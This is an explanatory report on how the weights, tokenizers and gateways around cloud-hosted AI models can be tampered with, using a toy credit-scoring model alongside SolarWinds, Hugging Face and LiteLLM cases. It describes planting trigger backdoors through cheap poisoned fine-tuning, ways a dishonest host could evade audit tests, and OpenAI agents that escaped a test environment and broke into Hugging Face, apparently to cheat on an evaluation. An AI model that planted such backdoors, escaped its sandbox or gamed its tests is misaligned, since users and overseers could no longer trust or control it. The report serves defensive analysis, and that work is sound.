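# Tampering with the weights of cloud-hosted AI models: supply-chain risks for firms that use AI through APIs

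## How a firm's request reaches a hosted model, and what can be changed on the way

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. Many firms now use AI this way. A lender's software, for instance, sends the text of a loan application over the internet to a large language model (LLM) in someone else's data centre, then acts on the answer it gets back. The lender is the customer firm, and it has no copy of the model and no access to the machines. The company that runs the model is the provider, which may not be the company that trained it.

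Tampering with a hosted model means making an unauthorised change to its weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine its answers) or to the software and instructions around them. It is a form of supply-chain attack, in which someone alters a product before it reaches its users. In the best-known case, SolarWinds in 2020, intruders hid code in a vendor's software updates. A firm that calls a hosted model installs nothing that it could inspect, and tampering can change the firm's decisions while the firm's own code stays the same.

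### A credit model with two weights

Suppose the lender's model computes

score = 0.6 × income + 0.4 × repayment record

with both inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and a repayment record of 0.6 scores 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54 and gets the loan. Now somebody changes the second weight from 0.4 to 0.3. The same applicant scores 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48, and the lender refuses. The lender's program has done what it always did: it sent two numbers, received a score and compared the score with 0.5. A review of that program would find nothing wrong with it.

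Testing could easily miss the change too. Cutting the second weight by 0.1 lowers each score by a tenth of the repayment record, which is at most 0.1. The lender still approves everyone who used to score 0.6 or more and still refuses everyone it refused before. The decision can change only for applicants who scored just above the cutoff, so a test set of clearly good and clearly bad applicants would get the same decisions before and after.

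Large models have billions of weights, and *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), says that no human can predict what a model will do by examining its weights. Testing the model's behaviour helps only partly, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

A backdoor exploits that gap with hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a date. In the toy model it could be a third term, 0.2 × t, where t is 1 if the application contains some odd phrase and 0 otherwise. Applications without the phrase get the same score as before, but adding it raises a score of 0.40 to 0.60. An LLM has no separate term that an inspector could spot, because its learned behaviour is spread across many weights.

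The weights are stored in a model file, which comes with some smaller files: the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model processes; the configuration; and the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format the model requires. Altering one of these smaller files can change the model's answers even if every weight is intact.

Hashes and signatures are two standard tools for protecting files. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A hash can show that two files differ, but not which one is right, so the publisher adds a signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key vouched for a certain hash. *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards agency NIST, names two assurances that a signature gives: the claimed signatory signed the data, and nobody has modified it since. A signature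 gives no assurance about quality, so it will still verify if the file already contained a backdoor when the publisher signed it. Both tools also need access to the file, which a firm using the model through an API doesn't have.

### One call, stop by stop

A request begins in the customer firm's own software, which puts together the model's name, the messages, instructions, permissions for any tools the model may use, and settings for generating the answer. The firm controls and can log everything up to this point.

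The request often goes next to a gateway, an intermediary that forwards calls to one of several providers. Sellers also call it a router or a relay. Firms use gateways because one address and one bill cover many models, and sometimes to get a lower price. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a gateway handles a request. The gateway checks the caller's key, picks a provider account from a pool that the operator manages, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. It then passes the answer back as it streams in and counts the tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill.

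The gateway handles requests and responses in plain text. Transport layer security, the usual web encryption, protects a single connection between two machines, but a request sent through a gateway crosses two connections, one from the firm to the gateway and one from the gateway to the provider. The gateway decrypts what arrives on one before sending it out on the other, so its operator can read the whole exchange. The operator can also change the instructions, choose another model or edit the response, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers*. Tampering can do more harm when the caller is an agent, a program that carries out actions specified in a model's response. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) distinguishes the text in a response, which a developer reads, from the structured command next to it, which the agent executes. An operator could alter only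 the command and leave the text unchanged.

The firm receives the answer, a model name, a token count and a record of charges from the gateway, but it usually can't see what the gateway sent upstream. The model name and the bill are weak evidence because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the gateway controls both. If a request passes through several gateways, a bad answer may show that something went wrong but not where. Some alteration is normal. Gateways convert between API formats, reuse stored answers, and switch to a fallback model when the customer has agreed to one.

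The request then reaches the provider and enters the rest of the serving stack, which is everything between a request and its answer. A router picks a server. The provider may add a system prompt, standing instructions that the customer firm never sees. Safety classifiers may screen the text. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the chips combine these with the weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. A sampling step then picks one. These last two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

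A hosted model rarely runs on a single machine. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs its Claude models on three families of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and spreads each model over tens of chips or more. A change can therefore reach some copies of a model and miss others, and two identical requests sent a minute apart may be handled differently. The provider controls this part of the path, along with the cloud company that owns the hardware if that is a separate firm. The customer sees none of it. The answer then returns through the gateway, whose operator has a second chance to edit.

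### Four changes that look alike from outside

Say the lender notices that its 0.54 applicant now scores 0.48. There are four quite different stories that would fit.

The provider may have announced an update. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the model name "chat-latest", which always points to a current ChatGPT model. OpenAI changed the model behind that name on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, and recommends other names for production use. Providers can also change how a model runs without changing its name. In February 2026 OpenAI sped up GPT-5.2 by about 40% without changing its weights, and in March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 reads images, after which some image tasks might give better results. OpenAI also announces retirements in advance. Its *Deprecations* records a notice on 2 June 2026 that several image models would be retired on 1 December.

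Anthropic makes a stronger promise in *Model IDs and versioning*, that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that the company doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. The request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can still change. Anthropic advises customers who notice odd behaviour on a stable ID to suspect an infrastructure update first. That is probably right nearly every time, but it gives a firm that is seeing the effects of tampering an innocent explanation for them.

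A hosted model's answers can also change because of an infrastructure fault. In August 2025 a bug at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more bugs appeared in the same weeks. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could drop the most probable token from consideration. None of the three involved an intruder. Users started complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual ones, and the company's own evaluations didn't pick up the problem. Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month and rolled out fixes during September. This took weeks even though the company had the weights, the servers and the logs, while a customer firm has only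 the answers.

A third possibility is substitution, where the provider or a gateway serves a cheaper model under the name of the one the customer ordered. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a provider that sends only a fraction ρ of requests to an older release, a smaller sibling or an unrelated model, and bills for the advertised one. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run, diverting 10% of the traffic saves 8% of the running cost (0.1 × 0.8). The customer can't detect the substitution from any single response.

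The substitute can also be a version of the same model that is cheaper to run. *AgentProv* (2026) includes quantized variants, which are copies whose weights the host has rounded to save memory and computation. In the toy model, a host that stored weights only in steps of 0.3 would keep 0.6 but round 0.4 to 0.3, the same change that lost the applicant the loan.

Real quantization is far finer than that, and many honest hosts use it. Cheating is hard to detect because honest providers serve the same model in many legitimate ways, each of which changes the answers slightly, as *API-TAIL* stresses. *AgentProv* reports that a provider's own system prompt can make text-based tests wrongly flag an honest provider for substitution. Motive is even harder to establish. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible reasons for a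 replaced model, and all three can produce the same text. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, cautions that a difference from the official service doesn't identify the cause, and that even a close match with another model doesn't establish what the operator intended.

The last case is hostile tampering, in which someone wants the model to give particular answers, such as approving certain applicants or writing insecure code for a certain customer. A cheating reseller saves money on each request it diverts, so it has reason to divert many, and a patient tester might notice the accumulated differences. Someone who plants a backdoor instead wants the model to behave normally until it receives the trigger.

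*Model Manipulation*, a page in RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt et al., 2026), describes an attacker who alters, replaces or steals a trained model and puts malicious functions into its weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. RAND rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high. The attacker needs some knowledge of how developers build and deploy models, but open model repositories and weak checks on where a model came from have made the attack easier. The ratings are based on expert judgement about what could happen, not on data about how often such attacks occur.

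### Where someone could alter the weights

The weights pass through several places on their way to answering a request, and different people can get at them in each.

| Place | What a change there could be | Who could make it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and build pipeline | Poisoned training data; altered code for training, saving or quantizing the model | An insider; an outside intruder; whoever supplied the data or the base model |
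| Model hub or storage bucket | An edited or swapped model file | An intruder with stolen credentials; an insider; anyone who uploads an altered copy of an open-weight model |
| Loading onto the server | The wrong file, or loading code that alters the right one | An insider; an intruder on the server; a reseller that runs its own servers |
| Memory of the running server | Overwritten weights or flipped bits, with the file on disk untouched | An intruder or insider who controls the machine; possibly another tenant of it |

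Changes made early can affect the most models, because developers often start from an existing model and train it further. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that a poisoned base model threatens every model derived from it. They also note that the code that saves or quantizes a model could alter the weights. If the publisher signs the file after that step, the altered weights will carry a valid signature.

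The next place where weights can be changed is storage. A model hub is a public site, such as Hugging Face, from which people download model files; a storage bucket is space that a provider rents in the cloud. An attacker needs write access to tamper with stored files, but no skill in training models. RAND lists stolen credentials, misconfigured systems and weak isolation between systems as the usual ways to get that access. On a hub, an attacker can more simply publish an altered model and wait for someone to download it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) counts models with trigger-activated backdoors on hubs among the supply-chain threats to agents.

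Some model file formats, including those that rely on Python's pickle, can run code when a program loads the file. A malicious model file can therefore give an attacker control of the server and every other model running on it.

The last place the weights can be changed is the server's memory. Once the server has loaded the weights, it computes from the copy in memory, so hashing the file on disk won't detect changes to that copy. Flipping a single bit, from 0 to 1 or the reverse, may be enough to change the result. In the common 32-bit format for numbers, flipping one particular bit of 0.4 turns it into 0.2, and the toy applicant would then score 0.42.

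The people in the right-hand column start with different levels of access. An insider already has the access that an outside intruder must first gain. A reseller of a closed model holds the customer's traffic but normally not the weights, so it can swap the model or rewrite the answer, but it can't edit the model. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, a reseller that runs its own servers can do all three. Another tenant is a different customer whose programs run on the same physical machine. It has no login and no access to the model file, so it would have to work through the shared hardware.

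### Who holds the weights in three common arrangements

The supply chain is shortest when a firm buys a closed model directly from its maker, because one company trains, stores and serves the model. But nobody outside that company has a reference copy, meaning a deployment that a tester trusts and can compare with the service under test. Customers therefore have to rely on the maker's promise that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, however likely the maker is to keep it.

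When a firm buys a closed model through a cloud platform, a second company usually holds the model too. On Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Data protection*, the maker delivers the model and AWS makes a deep copy of the maker's software into accounts that AWS owns and operates, and that the maker cannot access. AWS presents this as protection for customers, and it does hide their prompts from the maker, but it also prevents the maker from inspecting what runs under its name.

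A firm cannot tell from the platform's name who runs the model. Microsoft wrote in a post on securing models in Azure AI Foundry that it hosts every model on its own servers, with no live connection to the models' makers. Anthropic's newer documentation, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, describes a different arrangement for Claude. The customer pays through Azure, but Anthropic operates the service, on either Azure's infrastructure or Anthropic's, depending on a setting the customer chooses at deployment. The default is Azure's infrastructure for any model that offers both.

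Because of these differences, how much a bug affects a firm can depend on where it buys the model. In August 2025, a routing bug hit 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own API in its worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and touched less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud. But a tester who suspects one route to a closed model can at least compare it with another, as Wu and colleagues did when they sent the same questions to 20 relays and to the official APIs.

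An open-weight model from a third-party host involves the most companies. One company trains the model, a hub stores it, and a host downloads it, perhaps quantizes it, and serves it. A gateway may then resell access. Some hosts check the models they take in. Microsoft scans the most prominent models in its catalogue for malware, for backdoors such as hidden network calls, and for signs of tampering in the layers and weights, but it acknowledges that no scan catches everything.

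The advantage of this arrangement is that any outsider with enough hardware can check it by downloading the published weights, running a reference copy and comparing its outputs with the host's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers only hosts of open-weight models and bases its test on that comparison. It also notes that a dishonest host could evade the test by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

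## Recorded breaches and platform flaws, from SolarWinds in 2020 to Hugging Face in 2026

Outsiders have gained access to several places from which someone could alter a hosted model or its answers, including a model hub, the deployment systems of two cloud platforms and a popular gateway package. None of these break-ins is confirmed to have altered the weights behind a commercial AI service, but they show how far the intruders got and sometimes how long it took anyone to notice. The best-documented supply-chain attack, on SolarWinds, did not involve AI, but an attack on a model could follow almost the same steps.

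### SolarWinds: one file swapped for the length of a build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a set of tools for managing computer networks. Many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US government ran it (Krebs on Security, 2021). Programmers write Orion's source code, which a build server compiles into a working program. SolarWinds then signs the program, and customers install it as an update. The attackers changed Orion during compilation, after the programmers had finished with it and before the company signed it.

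SolarWinds says the attackers first broke into its development environment on 4 September 2019. Soon afterwards, they began testing whether they could insert their own code into Orion. The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, later found the tool they eventually used. CrowdStrike's report *SUNSPOT* describes the tool in detail and puts its likely build date at 20 February 2020.

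Sunspot started whenever the build server did and checked every second whether Microsoft's build program was running. If the program was building Orion, Sunspot backed up one source file and replaced it with a version containing Sunburst, a backdoor in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. When the build finished, Sunspot restored the original, so a developer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen nothing unusual.

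The attackers took care to avoid failed builds, which would have sent developers looking for the cause. Sunspot first computed a hash of the source file and made the swap only if the file was exactly the version the attackers expected. The added code switched off compiler warnings for its own lines. The attackers also built in a way to stop Sunspot cleanly, since killing it halfway through a swap could leave the source in a broken state. SolarWinds evidently had no check of its own on the integrity of its source code at the moment of compilation.

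SolarWinds then signed the infected update as it signed every release, so the signature was valid.

According to SolarWinds' timeline, the first infected update went out in late March 2020, and the attackers removed their tool from the build servers in June. That December the company told US securities regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an infected version. The attackers had no interest in most of them. SecurityWeek reported early on that a few hundred had received further malware. In February 2021 the White House gave a lower count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under 1% of the customers who may have installed the backdoor.

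FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered Sunburst while investigating a break-in to its own network. It traced the intruders to its Orion server, took the software apart and found the backdoor. Nobody had found it by verifying the update. FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, more than eight months after the first infected update. SC Media reported that SolarWinds later found two earlier customer support inquiries that appeared to be related to the attack. At the time they presumably looked like ordinary support questions, much as the complaints about Claude looked ordinary in August 2025.

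### The same steps applied to a model

Krebs on Security warned in January 2021 that the same method could work against many other major software makers. A company that trains models also builds and releases a product, and each stage of the attack has a counterpart in that process.

| In the SolarWinds attack | For a hosted model |
| --- | --- |
| The server that compiled Orion | The machines that train a model, or that convert or quantize the finished weights |
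| One source file, swapped during the build | Training data, training code or a conversion script, swapped while the job runs |
| Sunburst, inside the compiled program | A backdoor in the weights |
| The signed update | The released model file, with its hash or signature |
| The customer's network | The system that acts on the answers, such as the lender's approval program |
| Further malware for about a hundred chosen victims | A trigger that appears only in chosen requests |

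The closest match is the conversion or quantization that providers often perform on a model before serving it. Suppose the lender's provider keeps a master file with the weights 0.6 and 0.4, and a script turns it into the file that the servers load. An intruder on the machine that runs the script swaps the script during the job, so that the new file contains 0.6 and 0.3, and then puts the original back. The master file is unchanged. The provider signs the new file and every server confirms the signature, so the servers use the altered weights and the applicant who used to score 0.54 loses the loan.

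This intruder would have an easier time in one respect than the SolarWinds attackers. Source code has to compile, which is why Sunspot needed so many precautions. Weights are only numbers, and a server will load changed values without an error. A clumsy change could still make the model's answers noticeably worse, so the intruder would have to avoid lowering the provider's test scores.

A provider can protect the conversion step by running it twice, on machines that different people manage, and comparing the hashes of the results. This works if the script always produces the same output from the same input. SolarWinds adopted a similar approach after the attack, building its software in parallel in separate environments and comparing the results. Training is harder to protect this way because a second run of a large model would cost about as much as the first. It also normally wouldn't reproduce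 the same weights bit for bit, so a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

The comparison with SolarWinds fails here because weights have no readable source code. Orion had it, and investigators made heavy use of it. CrowdStrike could compare the injected code with a decompiled copy of the infected program and see that the two corresponded. FireEye had only the finished program, but could reconstruct readable code from it. The closest equivalent for weights is the training data and training code, but someone with clean copies of both still doesn't know what the weights should be.

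The comparison also fails at the customer's end, because an API customer installs nothing, which limits the damage. Sunburst gave the attackers a foothold inside each victim's network, whereas a tampered model can only give bad answers, unless the customer's software runs commands that the model writes. But installing nothing also rules out the kind of inspection that exposed Sunburst. FireEye had the infected file on its own server and could take it apart. CrowdStrike then published hashes and search rules for the attackers' tools, which other companies could run on their own machines. Customers can't search for altered copies of a hosted model, because those copies are on machines that the provider or its cloud company controls.

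Timing also differs. Orion customers who were slow to update escaped the infected versions, but a provider can change a hosted model for all of its customers in an afternoon, and they cannot postpone the change. The provider can repair the model just as quickly once it knows about the tampering.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Developers usually store finished open-weight models on Hugging Face, which holds more than 3 million of them. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with their usual safeguards switched off.

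Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, dating from 9 July to 13 July, when the company cut off their access. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure for about two and a half of those days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most of the actions failed. But agents can easily make thousands of attempts, and enough of these worked.

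Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face published the detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

Hugging Face believes that the agents wanted to cheat on a test they were taking. They had apparently inferred that the hub might hold solutions, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. METR, an independent evaluator, took a slightly different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), which said the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The agents had no reason to alter a model under either interpretation.

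*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the published accounts, lists an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a small set of source-code repositories among the systems and data the agents reached. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one secret object that held 136 keys. They also gained write access to source control, the system that holds a company's code and records every change to it.

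Write access of this kind could let an intruder change the company's own software, as happened at SolarWinds, though it doesn't by itself let anyone edit the models that users have uploaded. A model hub's software includes the part that stores and distributes model files. An intruder who altered that part could, in principle, give some downloaders a different file from the one on record.

Hugging Face found that nothing of the sort had happened. The evidence for this is strongest for the software that the company publishes. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on the blog of the IT company noze, reports that the published packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) matched their expected digests. This means they are bit for bit the files that the company had on record. Unless the agents could also alter that record,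 the match rules out tampering after the company recorded the digests.

The company also found no unauthorised commits (recorded changes to the code), branches or changes to the automated workflows that build its software. That rules out the obvious ways of misusing write access. These checks would not have detected Sunspot, which changed a file on the build server and restored it without leaving a commit. A digest recorded after such a build would match the infected file. The digests are therefore enough to rule out tampering with anything Hugging Face built before the agents arrived, but for anything built while they were inside, the build machines must also have been clean. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines afterwards, which protects later builds.

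In its first notice, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, while it described its own software as "verified clean". By 27 July it was firmer about the models, stating in a summary that appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that no customer-facing models or packages were affected. The reliability of that statement depends on how the company checked. Comparing each stored file with an older hash would be close to conclusive. Searching the logs for signs of tampering would be weaker evidence, particularly because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple scan recovered only a quarter of the secrets in the logs, and investigators recovered the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding key.

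A host that had recorded a hash of an open-weight model before 9 July could settle this for that model by downloading the file again and comparing the hashes. A firm that only calls the host's API could not run this check itself, but it could ask whether the host had.

Most of the published detail comes from Hugging Face itself. At the end of July, noze noted that no independent forensic team had confirmed the findings, although outside specialists had helped with the investigation. OpenAI's August report agrees on the main facts. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's code repositories and downloaded private source code, doing much of the work within 13 hours. OpenAI also admitted that one of its teams had seen its models reaching the open internet as early as late May.

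Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, but it can't take back the stolen source code. The code reveals how its systems work, so anyone who obtains it could more easily look for other flaws.

The agents' restraint also makes the clean result less reassuring. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Forlini that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the action. An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor in a popular model would have used the same two and a half days differently. The incident is good evidence that an outsider could get deep into a major hub and obtain write permissions, but it is weak evidence about whether Hugging Face would have stopped, or even noticed, a careful change to a model file.

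Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and says the hub will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem. If the deal goes through, Nvidia, which makes many of the chips that open-weight models run on, will also own the best-known repository of those models.

### A familiar name with a new owner

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an intruder could obtain a trusted name on Hugging Face without breaking into the hub. It called the problem Model Namespace Reuse.

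Models on the hub have two-part names, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1, where the first part is the account that published the model. Software often fetches a model by this name alone. When an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name. The new owner could then upload a different model as AIOrg/Translator_v1, and every program that still fetched the model by that name would receive the new one.

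If AIOrg simply deletes its account, the model disappears too, and users are warned because programs that fetch it fail until somebody takes over the name. Users get no such warning if AIOrg first transfers its models to another company, AIOrgNew, and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and no one has a reason to update their code. When a stranger registers AIOrg and uploads a model under the old name, the redirect stops and those programs fetch the stranger's model without interruption.

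Unit 42 tried this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face and marks the ones that Google has verified as deployable. Some of the verified models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to their own servers, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code ran and gave them access to the container that hosted the model, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the deployed endpoint's permissions, which gave them a starting point inside the user's Azure environment. They removed the malicious files after each test.

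Researchers demonstrated this on real services and then told the companies. They targeted the deployment machinery and did not change the weights behind any existing customer service. But whoever controls the name controls everything in the repository, including the weights. Someone could use this route to deliver a credit model with a weight of 0.3 where the original had 0.4, and no malicious code. The deployment would look normal, and the servers would make no suspicious connections.

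Google has scanned its list daily since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks the deployment of models whose authors have disappeared. This reduces the risk, but the scan misses a model if a stranger has already registered the missing author's name. Unit 42 considers anyone who fetches models by name alone still at risk. It found names that strangers could take over in thousands of open-source projects and in the catalogue of Kaggle, a Google site for data scientists, so a malicious model could also reach people who had never used Hugging Face directly.

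Unit 42 recommends fetching a particular commit of the model instead of whatever is currently published under its name. A commit's identifier is a hash of its contents and history, so someone who takes over the name can't practically upload different files under the old identifier. A firm that requested the old commit would get a failed download, which is inconvenient but safe. For sensitive uses, Unit 42 also advises keeping a scanned copy in storage that the firm controls.

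Whoever deploys the model controls both measures. The lender that calls a third-party host's API cannot see whether the host fetched the model by a fixed commit or only by name. Microsoft's scans of its catalogue are a separate safeguard, but malicious content is harder to detect when it consists of a few ordinary-looking numbers.

### Malicious code and altered weights are different problems

Unit 42's uploads worked because a model repository can contain programs as well as weights. Most of the "malicious models" in the news are dangerous because they include code that runs on the machine that loads the model. The repository may not contain a working model, and if it does, the model's answers may be fine.

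The code can sit inside the model file itself if the file is in the pickle format. A repository can also include separate Python files, which some models need because of their unusual design. Hive Security explains that the usual download command doesn't run these files unless the user allows it with a setting called trust_remote_code. This protection works only if the loading software enforces the setting, and flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, made it possible to bypass the check.

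In May 2026, attackers posted a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face without needing a flaw of that sort. They copied the description page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and used a nearly identical name. According to infosecge, more people then saw the repository on the hub's trending list as its download count climbed. Its malware stole data from users' machines and sent it to the attackers' server. The malware also checked for the isolated environments that security researchers use, to avoid detection.

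The counter reached 244,000 downloads, but that figure is probably a poor guide to the number of victims, which is unknown. The security company HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository appeared to be automatically generated, Claw Times reported. The downloads may have been inflated in the same way. HiddenLayer also found other repositories with the same malicious loader.

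Malicious code acts as soon as the model loads, and it has to read files, open a network connection or start another program, all of which a scanner or monitoring tool can look for. An altered weight does nothing until a request arrives, and then it only changes a number in a multiplication the model would perform anyway, so there is no forbidden operation to detect.

A host can avoid pickle by using a format such as safetensors, which stores only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. Loading a safetensors file should therefore run no code from the file. But the format does not detect altered weights, so guarding against tampering requires a different defence. A report that a model "passed a malware scan" or "uses a safe format" is evidence that the file is safe for the server to load, but not that the model's answers can be trusted.

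Malicious code that takes over a server could also alter the weights of any model there. In the cases on record, the attackers wanted passwords and keys. But those can also give access to model storage, so a malicious upload that alters no weights itself can still let an attacker alter them later. That later tampering is an inference. The reports on the fake repository describe the theft, and no one has traced a tampered model back to it.

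### LiteLLM, a gateway that firms install themselves

API customers generally install nothing, but some firms run their own gateway instead of paying a reseller. A common choice is the Python package LiteLLM, which had over 95 million downloads a month when attackers compromised it in March 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*).

The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, compromised Trivy, a tool that scans code for security problems, on 19 March. On 23 March they also compromised tools from Checkmarx, a security company, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in the automated pipeline that builds and publishes their package. The compromised scanner probably exposed their credentials for publishing on PyPI, the public site from which Python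 programmers install packages. On 24 March TeamPCP used that access to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

As with Orion, LiteLLM's source code was clean. Researchers at Endor Labs and JFrog found the malicious code in the packages on PyPI but not in the project's public GitHub repository, according to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. A firm that reviewed every line on GitHub before installing the package would therefore have missed the malicious code. The SolarWinds attackers altered the build and let the company publish it, while the LiteLLM attackers used the project's credentials to publish their own versions.

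The malicious versions were discovered much faster than Sunburst, which went unnoticed for eight months. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports that they were available for about three hours before PyPI quarantined the package, though other reports give a shorter window. It also puts normal traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day, which would be about 425,000 in three hours (3.4 million × 3/24). The number of affected firms must be far smaller, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many of them ask for an older version. Anyone can download a PyPI package and inspect its contents, and several security companies do this as a business, but a closed model can't be inspected this way by anyone outside the provider.

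The malicious versions searched for login keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files where developers often store passwords. They also contained tools for spreading through a firm's cluster of servers, and they left behind a program that could fetch further instructions. The day after the release, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) issued a national advisory. LiteLLM warned in a notice that any system that had installed or run the packages might have exposed its credentials.

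A gateway holds a firm's keys to every AI provider it uses through APIs, so malware there can steal them. A thief can use the keys to send requests at the firm's expense, but not to access the provider's weights. Malicious code in the gateway could also switch the model or edit its answers, as a dishonest reseller can. Accounts of the LiteLLM attack describe theft and lasting access, not edited answers, but the attackers could have edited them.

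Firms that had pinned their software to an earlier version and didn't upgrade that day would not have installed the malicious packages. For the others, removing the malicious version was not enough. The security company Sonatype advised them to replace every credential that an affected machine could have exposed and to look for anything the attackers had left behind. In many cases, it said, the safest course would be to rebuild the affected systems from a known clean state.

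## Experiments that alter a model file before it is served

Researchers have altered stored models in at least five ways, mostly using open-weight models and modest hardware. They had the complete model file, chose the trigger themselves and ran the altered copy on machines they controlled. The experiments show what an intruder could do after getting write access to a file that a provider is about to serve, but none shows that an outsider could place an altered file inside a large provider's service.

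The table shows each method applied to the lender's model, score = 0.6 × income + 0.4 × repayment record. As before, t is 1 if the application contains some odd phrase and 0 otherwise.

| Method | What changes | What stays the same | In the lender's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Further training on poisoned examples | Many weights, most of them slightly, or a small add-on set of weights | Tokenizer, chat template and software | The model learns an extra term, 0.2 × t |
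| Direct editing | A few chosen weights | All the other weights | Somebody overwrites 0.4 with 0.3 |
| Tampering with a memory component | A look-up table, or the weights that connect it to the rest | The main network | A separate table holds a bonus of 0.2 for the phrase |
| Changing the computation graph | The list of operations stored in the file | The learned weights | A new step adds 0.2 when the phrase appears |
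| Changing the tokenizer or chat template | How text turns into numbers, or numbers into text | The weights and the operations | The model answers "refuse" and the file prints "approve" |

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, so the altered model can score as well as the original if none of them contains the trigger. Adding more questions of the same kind won't help. The attacker can also run the benchmark and adjust the file until the score looks normal. An edit without a trigger, such as the change to 0.3, is riskier for the attacker because it also affects ordinary applicants near the cutoff.

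### Further training on a few poisoned examples

Companies routinely fine-tune a finished model, training it a little more on a small set of examples to fit it to a task. To plant a backdoor this way, an attacker mixes clean examples with poisoned ones that pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. Training adjusts the weights to fit both kinds, so the model learns to produce that behaviour when the trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise.

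In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion weights. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes a training set of 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. Training changed only an adapter, a small extra set of weights that the team then merged into the model. The run took about two and a half hours on one rented chip and cost about $8, and the total was less than $50.

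The team connected the model to Codex CLI, an OpenAI program that lets a model run commands on a developer's computer. On 50 test requests with the trigger phrase, the model produced the attacker's command every time. In the full demonstration, that command fetched a script that sent out the project's credentials. On 50 requests without the phrase, the model made the correct call every time, but this is a small test. A model that got 5% of normal requests wrong would still pass all 50 about one time in 13 (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

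The altered weights contained only the web address of a script, so whoever controls that address can replace the script months later without changing the model. The same attack could work against a firm that calls such a model through an API, because the command arrives in the model's answer and the firm's own agent runs it.

The "abliterated" models in the title are copies edited to stop them refusing requests. ProjectDiscovery considers them the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them.

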